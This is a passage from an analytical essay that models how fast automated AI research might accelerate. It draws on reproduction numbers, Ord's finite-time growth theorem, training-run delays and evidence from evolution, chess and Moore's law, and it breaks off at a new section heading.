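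But capability can still matter indirectly, since more capable AI may produce more results that survive testing. In Burtsev's simulations, the share of results that survive rises with capability, so each simulated system that crosses the threshold does so at a specific level of capability. That level depends on the laboratory as well as the AI, so no single level applies everywhere.

He also finds that faster research need not bring a laboratory closer to the threshold. In the Jones equation with λ at 0.6, doubling compute speeds up discovery by 52 per cent at first. But the easy improvements also run out sooner, so λ, β and *r* stay the same. The speed of progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a process has passed the threshold, especially since one that has only just passed it may accelerate too gradually for anyone to notice.

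This result holds in Burtsev's simplest model, but he allows that compute could also raise the reproduction number. More chips, for instance, might let a laboratory test ideas it would otherwise have dropped, and so raise the surviving share.

Another exception arises when people and AI work side by side. Suppose their work is interchangeable and each group supplies as much effort as 100 researchers. Making the AI 1 per cent more efficient then adds only 0.5 per cent to the total, so an *r* of 1.2 gives an effective value of only 0.6. With nine times as many chips, AI would supply 90 per cent of the effort and the effective value would be 1.08, so buying chips would take the laboratory across the threshold of 1. Hiring another 200 people would then speed up research but lower the value to 0.9 until better AI made up the lost share.

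Cunningham and colleagues make a similar argument using budgets. If companies divide their spending sensibly between researchers, experiments and running AI, the share they spend on running AI indicates how much a little more AI labour would add to research. Even a large improvement in AI would have a limited effect at first in a laboratory that spent little on running it.

### When a research approach runs out

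The Jones equation has a constant β, so a process that starts above the threshold stays above it. Burtsev also considers a research approach with a finite limit, *X*, and makes the hardening rate proportional to 1/(*X* − *x*), where *x* is the level reached so far. The rate doubles each time the remaining distance halves. If the feedback gain is bounded, the hardening rate eventually outgrows it, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1.

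In one of Burtsev's examples, the reproduction number crosses the threshold of 1 twice. The surviving share starts at a half and rises as AI improves, while the distance to the limit shrinks. As a result, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, passes 1 about 11 per cent of the way to the limit, peaks at 1.06 near 20 per cent, and falls back below 1 at about 30 per cent. The self-amplifying period is short and weak, but the system keeps the lead it gained. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, not as estimates.

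The reproduction number falls back below the threshold because the formula assumes a limit, so the formula cannot show that real AI research has one nearby. A new network design or training method could also push the limit outwards and raise the reproduction number at once. Burtsev expects a series of such breakthroughs to produce separate bursts of acceleration. Each burst would end when its approach reached its limit, much like Newman's series of S-curves.

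### Efficiency and the range of tasks

In the Jones equation, having more AI workers can make up for anything they do badly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer science students could then outperform a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a chip can do on tasks AI can already perform, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform.

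Each kind of improvement has its own return to research, and growth accelerates only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but research is still held up by the tasks people have to do. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. The lower of the two returns determines what eventually happens to the growth rate, however high the other is.

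In this model, acceleration requires the share of tasks left to people to keep shrinking fast enough, but AI doesn't have to take over every task. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 as before, the human share must fall by more than 44 per cent each time *A* doubles if extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. If tasks can partly make up for one another, to the degree Tadepalli assumes, a fall of more than 20 per cent is enough.

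A laboratory could therefore accelerate for a long time before automating the last human step, as long as the share of work done by people kept shrinking at that pace. But if that share stopped shrinking at 1 per cent, for example because people had to approve every training run, the acceleration would stop too.

### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

AI laboratories publish papers, hire one another's staff and use some of the same tools, so an improvement at one can speed up research at another. Burtsev extends his model to a network of laboratories. For each pair, he estimates how much an improvement at one adds to research at the other, relative to how quickly research at the other gets harder.

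Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each unit of improvement in one also produces 0.4 units in the other. If both improve by one unit, each then gains 0.7 units from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1. Since this is more than the original unit, the pair is above the threshold, although neither laboratory would be on its own.

The transfers have to go both ways. If one laboratory copied everything from the other and gave nothing back, the pair's reproduction number would stay at 0.7. For two laboratories that are each below 1, the pair's number exceeds 1 when the product of the two transfers is greater than the product of the two shortfalls. Here each shortfall is 0.3, so the product of the transfers must exceed 0.09. Transfers of 0.9 in one direction and 0.2 in the other would be enough.

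Burtsev simulates three networks of this kind:

| Network | Research effort | Exchange of improvements | Time from general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | standard | weak | 6.1 years |
| Open ecosystem | 20 per cent lower | strong | 2.8 years |
| Global competition | 20 per cent higher | uneven and slow | 4.4 years |

The open network makes this transition fastest despite putting in the least effort, though the competing blocs reach general AI first. Burtsev chose all the inputs for illustration, so the ranking could change with other values.

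The result also depends on what the laboratories share. In the model, a laboratory can benefit from a rival's progress without using up its own easy discoveries. This seems reasonable for a better coding assistant, which can help a rival find things that neither laboratory has found. It is less reasonable for a published training method that the rival would soon have discovered anyway, because copying it uses up one of the rival's easy improvements. I therefore expect shared tools to do more than shared results to bring a group of laboratories over the threshold.

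The same arithmetic applies to different kinds of research within one company. Cunningham and colleagues consider one line of work that makes training more efficient and another that makes finished models more efficient to run. More efficient training leads to more capable AI, which helps with both kinds of work. With models that are more efficient to run, the company can use more AI researchers on the same chips to look for better training methods. Together, the two lines of work can cross the threshold even if neither could alone. A company that measured only its training algorithms might therefore underestimate how close it was to the threshold.

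### The loop through revenue and chips

In the formulas so far, compute is fixed or grows for outside reasons. But better AI can earn money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the software loop. The extra chips can be used for larger training runs, which make AI more capable, or to run experiments and AI researchers, which speed up discovery.

Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, so that it would fade without help. Also suppose that:

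- AI that is 1 per cent more capable brings in 0.2 per cent more revenue, and the company's spending on chips keeps pace with its revenue;
- a 1 per cent rise in either *A* or training compute makes AI 1 per cent more capable;
- β is 0.5, and 1 per cent more compute for experiments and AI researchers makes discoveries 0.3 per cent faster.

The loop through larger training runs adds 0.2. The loop through experiments and AI researchers adds 0.2 × 0.3/0.5, or 0.12. The total is 1.02, just above the threshold. This calculation no longer treats chips as an outside input, so the acceleration is self-sustaining only in the wider sense that the business pays for its own growth.

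Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Research in one sector can help research in others, as when better software helps people design better chips, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They find that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough.

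The six-year figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, and no economy can become infinite. The more useful finding is that software research doesn't have to cross the threshold by itself. This matters for Vinding's objection that shortages of hardware and energy would hold AI back. The shortages might be real, but an AI boom would also pay for factories and power stations to relieve them.

Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of advanced AI finds that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself greatly raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up that rise but might not cause it alone. On this view, physical production deserves at least as much attention as software.

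The wider loop is slower, however. A company can release better code within days, but power stations and chip factories take years to build. One company can buy more chips without affecting their price much, but if the whole industry did, prices would probably rise. AI companies also pay for most of their research with investors' money instead of current revenue. This lets the loop start before the revenue arrives, but if investors lost confidence, the loop could break while the technology was still improving.

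### Acceleration in some abilities and not others

The "narrow" acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe is possible because the core loop depends only on the abilities that help AI find better algorithms. The condition for *A* to accelerate doesn't include the broad capabilities that most of the economy needs.

Whether broad capabilities would accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in *A*, and on whether that gain shrinks. Suppose *A* grows by 1 per cent a week, and each 1 per cent makes AI 0.4 per cent better at most other work. Broad capability then grows by 0.4 per cent a week. If the growth of *A* speeds up to 2 per cent a week but each 1 per cent now brings only 0.2 per cent, broad capability still grows by 0.4 per cent a week, even though *A* is growing twice as fast.

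The gain might shrink in this way because AI can practise some tasks far more easily than others. A program can measure within minutes whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a business strategy works may take years and produce very little data. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect a narrow acceleration to include mathematics and software engineering as well as AI research, and progress to be slower in messier fields.

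The separation might not last. An AI trying only to improve its scores could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help most in fields where data are scarce, and could quickly broaden a narrow acceleration.

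## How fast improvements would compound

Above the threshold, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency (*A*) takes less time than the last, but the threshold does not determine how long any doubling takes. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take about fifteen times as long as the first, or fifteen years if the first takes a year and fifteen months if it takes a month.

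In the Jones equation, an improvement also speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In a real laboratory, it must first pass through the self-improvement cycle. The time this takes, called the generation time, may be much longer than the later doubling times in the equation.

### What happens in one round

A person or an AI has an idea and tests it in an experiment. If the idea works, the laboratory uses it in a training run, evaluates the new model and gives that model to the people and AI agents who do its research. The improvement can help produce the next one only after these steps are complete.

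Published figures cover only some of these steps. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, puts the training run for a leading model at about three months and the gap between leading models at one to two years. Burtsev assumes the whole round takes half a year, which he considers plausible but did not measure. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a language model learns from a large body of text) and the reinforcement learning that follows.

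Release dates are a poor substitute for such reports, because training runs can overlap. A company with three staggered runs of three months each can release a model every month, but each model began training three months before its release, with the methods the company had at that time.

The length of a round also depends on what the improvement changes. Ord's examples range from seconds for a better scaffold (the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools) to months for better pretraining and decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-printing method. He expects the seconds-long loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

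Suppose a better scaffold could double a model's research output, and an AI finds that scaffold in a day. Output doubles, then stays at that level until a new model arrives. If a new model arrives every three months, and each one has similar room for a better scaffold, the long-run pace of improvement depends on the time between models and hardly at all on how quickly the AI finds each scaffold.

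The one-off gains can still be large. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, single innovations in prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning have often improved performance in particular domains as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat the software loop separately from the slower loops that run through chips. If the fast loops can't sustain growth by themselves, the slow ones determine how fast it happens, as the delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile.

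### When growth could become infinite

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, in which infinitely many doublings fit into four years, had a predecessor in the work of the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) predicted that human-level AI would arrive between 2022 and 2076. In the toy model that went with this forecast, as Ord retells it, AI improves chips, and successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, as in Yudkowsky's argument. Every round brings the same gain, so the whole effect comes from the rounds getting shorter.

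Ord asks what happens if they don't. Most models of self-improvement treat feedback as continuous, which is a good approximation when the steps are tiny. For example, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, so the howl rises in steps too short for anyone to hear. The steps in AI research can last for months, so the approximation may not hold there.

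Suppose *A* starts at 1 and improves at a yearly rate equal to its own square. With continuous feedback, it reaches infinity after one year. If the gains arrive only at the end of each year, *A* reaches 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. It grows very fast but is finite at every date. Larger gains would not change that, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

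Ord's theorem says that *A* becomes infinite in finite time only if two conditions both hold, and that it always does so if they do:

- **The Zeno condition:** the rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains eventually add up to more than any limit.

Rounds that each take 10 per cent less time than the last meet the Zeno condition. If the first takes a year, all of them fit into ten years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not meet it, because their total length has no limit. The boundlessness condition is much easier to satisfy. Adding one unit per round is enough, and so are shrinking gains if they shrink slowly enough.

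The theorem has little to do with how fast *A* grows at any level people are likely to care about, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first process, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* of a year and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. In the second, the rounds shrink slightly faster (the *n*th takes 1/*n*^1.01 of a year) and the *n*th round adds only 1/*n* to *A*. If both start at 1, then after a little over two years the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached about 3. Yet only the second ever becomes infinite, about a century after it starts.

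A forecast that growth will stay finite is not very reassuring. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI's error rate on a fixed set of tasks falls to zero, the average time between its errors becomes infinite. Ord thinks the length of task an AI can reliably complete is such a measure, so a sharp rise in task length might show only that AI had mastered the kind of task in the test.

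### When the rounds stop shrinking

Ord considers it very unlikely that companies could make the rounds arbitrarily short, so he expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth at their own pace. As AI takes over, the rounds shorten towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Eventually *A* nears some ceiling and levels off.

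For example, suppose every round raises *A* by 50 per cent. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. It takes 24 rounds, or about nine years, to reach that minimum, by which time *A* has grown roughly 17,000-fold. From then on, *A* multiplies by about 130 every year, compared with 1.5 in the first year. At the end of the tenth year, *A* is about 650,000, whereas it would have become infinite without the minimum.

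The steady exponential phase depends on each round adding the same percentage. Ord finds this plausible but allows for other patterns, and the return to research (*r*) is one reason to expect them. If *r* is below 1, the percentage gain shrinks with each round, so growth slows even though the rounds stay just as short. The gain rises when *r* is above 1, and growth keeps accelerating, but the minimum round length prevents it from becoming infinite. Either the minimum round length or a fall in *r* below the threshold of 1 might therefore be the first to slow a laboratory's progress.

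### How a delay limits acceleration

To work out how much a fixed delay matters, Burtsev calculates how quickly a small disturbance would grow, such as a laboratory getting 1 per cent ahead of where it would otherwise have been. However much effort the laboratory adds, its lead can't grow at a rate above ln(*R*)/τ, where *R* is his reproduction number (equal to *r* in the simplest case) and τ (tau) is the delay.

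A lead can't compound until the laboratory has used it to build the next AI. With enormous research effort, the laboratory uses up the benefit of its latest AI almost at once and then has to wait for the next one. Each cycle takes τ and multiplies the lead by at most *R*. If τ is half a year, the lead takes at least 1.9 years to double at *R* = 1.2 and at least half a year at *R* = 2. Cutting τ to one month would cut both minimum times by a factor of six.

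The table gives the time a small lead takes to double under Burtsev's equation when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that *R* is 1.2.

| Doubling time of *A* | Lead doubles, no delay | Lead doubles, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 12 days | 4 months | 2.3 years |
| 1 day | 10 days | 1.9 years |

Without a delay, a lead doubles each time *A* doubles ten times, no matter how quickly that happens. With a half-year delay, making research 120 times as fast makes the lead grow less than three times as fast.

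The limit applies to how quickly progress accelerates, not to how fast it is. A laboratory where *A* doubled every day would be transforming its technology very quickly, whether or not its lead was growing. So a long generation time is reassuring mainly if research is still fairly slow when the process crosses the threshold.

Burtsev's simulations illustrate what this could mean over a longer period. He measures capability from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the present research approach), and places general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The rows all use a delay of half a year and differ only in the strength of the feedback. The peak values of *R* follow from his formula.

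| Scenario | Peak *R* | Years to general AI | Years to superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 years |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 years |
| Weakly above the threshold | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 years |
| Temporary take-off | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 years |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 years |

As in Burtsev's other simulations, the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them. He set the pace of progress without feedback so that general AI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. The 72 years then follow from his assumption that progress becomes much harder near the limit, and are not a forecast of how long research would take without AI's help.

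Two results in the table don't depend on the exact dates. First, feedback well below the threshold still brings the higher mark forward by 22 years, because a modest speed-up has a long time to accumulate. Second, in the bottom row, the interval between the two marks is shorter than the half-year delay, so the AI that reaches the first mark has no time to help with the research that reaches the second. Its less capable predecessors have already sped up research enough to get there. A long generation time therefore wouldn't guarantee a long pause between an AI about as capable as people and one far beyond them.

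### Whether training time could prevent an explosion

Training is the most obvious source of delay. If every new model needed a three-month run, even a smarter system would have to wait three months for the results. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one. Some improvements don't need a full training run, such as better scaffolds, short fine-tuning and changes to parts of an existing model. And if a company makes training 30 times as efficient, it can use a factor of three to shorten a two-month run to about three weeks, and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

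Forethought's note on retraining estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. Its central guess is that without retraining, *A* has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though it could be as few as two times or more than ten. (In the Jones equation, *A* has to double five times if λ exceeds β by 0.2, and ten times if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5.) With retraining, doubling the pace also requires halving the length of a training run, which uses up one more doubling of efficiency. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay is proportionally larger if acceleration would otherwise have been very quick. For example, if one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the laboratory needs two with it.

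That calculation assumes companies have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up. The same note models a sudden handover, in which AI takes over all the research while training still takes 100 days and software efficiency initially doubles in about a month. The table gives the number of months until *A* becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of *A* before the pace doubles | Without retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
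|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Here retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when AI takes over the research, unless improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. An explosion that fast is much more plausible if training runs take only a month by then.

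Training runs have recently been getting longer rather than shorter. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training leading language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also argued that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, a limit the trend would reach around 2027.

But the best length for a run depends on how fast methods are improving. Suppose a company needs a model by a fixed date, has a fixed number of chips, and can't change its methods during training. Starting earlier allows more training time but means using older methods. The best run lasts about 1.44 times as long as *A* takes to double. If *A* doubles every six months, that is 8.7 months, close to Epoch AI's limit. If *A* doubles every month, the best run lasts about six weeks, and if it doubles every week, ten days. Companies would have a strong reason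 to shorten training as research accelerated. The long runs of recent years are weak evidence that they couldn't do so.

How far they could go is less clear. The argument that training need only delay an explosion rests on the assumption that run length could eventually approach zero if each run can be somewhat shorter than the last. Ord proves that infinite growth also requires the runs to shrink quickly, and he expects them to reach a minimum length. Forethought's model can reach infinity only because it treats retraining as continuous rather than as a series of separate rounds. The months in the table are best read as rough estimates of when progress would become extremely fast.

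Steps other than training could also set the minimum length of a round of improvement. If evaluating a new model and approving its use took a month however good the AI was, a round would take at least a month even if training were instant. This gives companies and governments some control over the speed of improvement, because they can decide how long a laboratory must test a model before using it for research.

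A shortage of training data might also slow each round. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives two reasons why it might. AI companies now improve their data partly by drawing on human experts, who can't demonstrate skills beyond the human level. And while today's models had millions of human examples of current techniques, there would be no textbooks, blog posts or code to teach the next model a technique that AI had just invented. AI would have to produce such material itself, which would take considerable computing power.

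The essay argues that these problems would lengthen every step by a similar proportion, perhaps 50 per cent. An acceleration that would have taken eight months would then take twelve, but each step would still be shorter than the one before. This is right if the proportion stays the same. But if each new technique were harder to teach than the last, the effect would be like that of a higher β, and it could end the acceleration.

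### How fast the first year might be

The initial pace depends less on feedback than on how much research labour arrives when AI takes over the research. A company that has trained a leading model can run a very large number of copies of it on the same chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* estimated in early 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to roughly a month or two. Christiano expected AI to continue at the human pace at first, which fits a gradual handover better than a sudden one.

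The same paper calculates what could follow if the first doubling took a month and the number of chips stayed fixed. It assumes that twice as much research labour makes discoveries twice as fast (λ = 1). If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer, but *A* still rises about thirtyfold in ten months. If *r* is 3, those doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and *A* becomes infinite in the model before the end of the third month.

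The paper's range for *r* with fixed hardware, about 0.5 to 2, includes values on both sides of the threshold. Neither calculation allows for training time. At *r* = 0.7, this omission matters only moderately, because each doubling takes weeks or months and training can overlap with research. At *r* = 3, the laboratory would have to complete each round in a few days within two months of the handover, so the fastest forecasts are the most likely to be limited by the minimum time a generation takes.

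Holding the number of chips fixed, by contrast, underestimates growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That growth comes largely from factories and orders that companies planned well in advance, so it would continue for a while whatever happened to software. If the compute available to AI researchers grew at the same rate, a process with an *r* of 0.7 would settle into doubling *A* about every four months instead of fading.

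## Evidence from evolution, chess and the history of technology

Every forecast of speed depends on the return to research (*r*). Until AI began doing AI research, nobody could observe that return directly, so both sides argued from older cases. Yudkowsky lists about a dozen in his 2013 report, and their growth curves differ. Computer chips improved exponentially and chess ratings rose in a straight line, while science seems to need ever more papers to produce the same amount of change. He warns against picking the case that matches one's forecast, since all of them are true and describe different relationships. Each case's relevance to AI depends on its inputs, its outputs, and whether the outputs helped with the next round of work.

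### Brains and natural selection

Yudkowsky relies most on human evolution. In his rough dating, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early human ancestor with a small brain, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had needed ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval would have been much longer than the first.

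He admits that three named fossils are arbitrary markers. But brain size also grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate, and that growth is informative because the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's brain. This counts against the idea that better minds always need exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough.

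The argument is weaker if natural selection for intelligence grew stronger over time, because stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as further gains became harder. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did grow stronger, as human ancestors came to compete more with their brains. He answers with a result from population genetics, that a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 768 generations. Mutations with smaller benefits spread less often and more slowly, so brains would have stopped evolving if the benefit of each new mutation had dwindled to almost nothing.

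That is still consistent with a large fall in returns. A mutation with a fitness advantage of 0.3 per cent has a 0.6 per cent chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 7,700 generations to do so. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 190,000 years, well within the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. The formula also depends on how much a mutation improves fitness, not on how much intelligence it adds. If intelligence became ten times as useful, a mutation could add a tenth as much of it and spread just as readily. Yudkowsky considers this a strained reading of the record, but it fits his own view that competition came to depend more on brains.

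Even a straight line would not support as strong a conclusion as he draws. If a constant push produces steady progress, each doubling takes twice as much effort as the last, so β is 1 in the Jones equation. When the improving mind itself supplies the push, growth is exponential if λ is 1 and gradually slows if λ is 0.6. For an explosion, research ability would have to rise more steeply than the line. It may well, since a human can do far more than four times as much science as a chimpanzee. If research ability rose with the cube of brain size, for example, β would be one third, and *r* would be 1.8 at λ = 0.6. Nobody knows the right conversion, so the fossils are compatible with values of *r* on both sides of the threshold.

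The steps that were difficult for evolution may also differ from those that are difficult for engineers. Evolution rarely produces a wheel because the half-finished versions are useless, whereas an engineer can plan the whole design in advance. Yudkowsky therefore expects each stage of intelligence to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. He would be astonished if they took 80 years to build an AI like *Homo erectus* and another 90 to get from there to *Homo sapiens*, because the second stage was a small addition to a brain that already existed. But programs beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably recognise everyday objects, the reverse of the order in which evolution produced these abilities, so a step that was short for evolution need not be short for engineers.

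Yudkowsky himself raises a further reason for caution. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved on Earth may make the task look easier than it was. He imagines a large crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, whether a given lock normally takes ten hours or a hundred, so their times would not show how lucky they were.

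By the same logic, evolution's very hard steps should lie far apart in Earth's history. Complex cells and multicellular life are plausible examples, since each took about a billion years. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short for such a step, so this bias hardly affects the argument from human ancestors. It could make us greatly underestimate how hard the steps before the first mammals were, though engineers might still find those steps easy.

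### Culture as an alternative explanation

Much of the difference between what people and chimpanzees can achieve may come from outside the individual brain. There are far more people, and language and writing let each generation start from what earlier ones learned. If that explains why humans reached the Moon, the human lead is mostly a one-time gain from learning to accumulate knowledge, and a better brain would probably not let an AI repeat that gain.

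Yudkowsky's first answer to this objection is that humans may be only slightly past the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AIs might copy a complete skill from one to another. He concedes that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot. But the printing press only made sharing more efficient, and the gains that followed it seem larger than those from speech or writing.

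A related argument is that humans crossed a threshold of generality, beyond which a mind can understand anything understandable. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. He accepts that human ancestors crossed important thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has already crossed all of them.

The cultural explanation weakens any inference from bigger brains to better AI, but it is less clearly an argument for slow progress. Language models learn from human writing, so they begin with much of the knowledge that people took millennia to collect, and thousands of copies can work on adding to it. How fast they could add to it depends on how hard the next discoveries are, which we can't infer from the history of culture.

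### Chess ratings and chess software

Chess offers better measurements. Felten's logarithmic model, from his post for CITP, is based on chess ratings that rose in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues that found similar patterns in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He concludes that exponential growth in computing capacity brings at best linear growth in intelligence.

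Yudkowsky uses chess to argue that software matters more than hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. Deep Rybka 3, a 2008 program, reached 3,202 on a desktop processor running at 2.4 billion operations a second. It had a 500-point lead with a fifth of the computing power, enough to score about 95 per cent against Deep Blue. The comparison is rough because the two ratings come from different pools of opponents, and Deep Blue's computing figure excludes its hundreds of special-purpose chess chips.

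The small gain in rating from each doubling of computing power, which sceptics cite, is compatible with the large saving in computing power from better software, which Yudkowsky cites. If doubling the hardware adds 60 points to any given program, a lead of 500 points is worth a little over eight doublings. Combined with the fivefold difference in hardware, that would make Rybka's software about 1,600 times as efficient as Deep Blue's. Algorithmic efficiency (*A*) would have doubled almost every year for eleven years, while the rating rose by about 45 points a year.

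The saving is more relevant to self-improvement, but it does not show how much harder each doubling was for the programmers to find. Chess programs also don't design their successors, so neither the straight line nor the exponential curve describes what a feedback loop would do.

Chess does provide evidence on the narrower question of whether progress becomes harder at the human level. Program ratings kept rising at the same rate as they passed those of the best human players. People went on improving programs that could already beat them, and further gains were not harder just because no human had ever played that well. Chess is only one game, with a perfect test of success, but in this case Yudkowsky was right to expect that difficulty would not jump just above human ability.

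### Moore's law and the number of researchers

Economists have measured how much research effort progress takes in several industries, which the chess record does not show. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They found that effort was rising and productivity was falling in every case they studied. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. Keeping up the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

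Thorstad also cites drug and agricultural research. US regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. He says this is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI systems doing research would face it too.

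That is correct, but it does not settle whether AI research would speed up. The table compares two industries that both improve at a steady pace for 43 years and need 18 times as many researchers by the end, so productivity per researcher falls equally in both. The first column uses the figures for chips from 1971 to 2014, assuming a doubling every two years, and the second is invented.

| | Chips | Slower industry |
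|---|---|---|
| Rise in number of researchers | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Doublings of the product | 21.5 | 3 |
| Extra researchers needed for each doubling | 14 per cent | 162 per cent |
| Implied *r* | about 5 | about 0.7 |

Now suppose the product is the researchers themselves, so that each doubling of the product doubles the workforce. The first industry needs only 14 per cent more researchers per doubling to keep up its pace, so its progress accelerates. The second needs 162 per cent more, so its progress slows down. An eighteenfold fall in productivity is therefore compatible with either outcome. The outcome depends on how much the product improved while productivity fell, and chips improved by a factor of about three million.

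The *r* of 5 describes the chip industry, not AI, and it is probably too high even for chips, because chip-makers also drew on discoveries by outsiders whom the count may miss. Denser chips can run more AI researchers only after someone builds a factory to make them. Past returns also may not last. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars.

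Yudkowsky asked Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might increase at the same rate as the intelligence of the machines designing them. Yudkowsky thought this coincidence unlikely. He argued that if human engineers produced the old trend, faster engineers should beat it, unless chips became much harder to design at exactly the moment AI took over. This is a good argument for a faster Moore's law, though how much faster would depend on factories and physical experiments, as progress at Intel does.

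Other industries look less favourable than chips. An essay published by the OECD reports that US corn yields rose by a fairly constant 1.5 bushels per acre a year between 1980 and 2008, while research effort stayed about the same. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas became harder to find, because the growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent a year. Others would disagree, because the same effort kept producing the same absolute gain. β is 1 under either description, as with the straight line for brain size. If research effort rose in proportion to yields, as it might in a self-improving system, yields would grow exponentially at best.

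Researchers also disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, examine firms' research, patents and growth over four decades. They find that firms now get more patents from each unit of research, and that firms whose patenting grows faster still have faster productivity growth. The growth left over after allowing for patents has declined. But patents vary widely in value, so a rising number is weak evidence that good ideas are as easy to find as before.

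EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* considers what each finding would mean for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, growth is slow because each researcher contributes less, and adding many AI researchers would speed it up. If the obstacle lies elsewhere, more researchers would help less. That possibility matters more for the wider economy than for an AI laboratory, which can use a better training method in its own research without waiting for customers to adopt it.

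### The growth of the world economy

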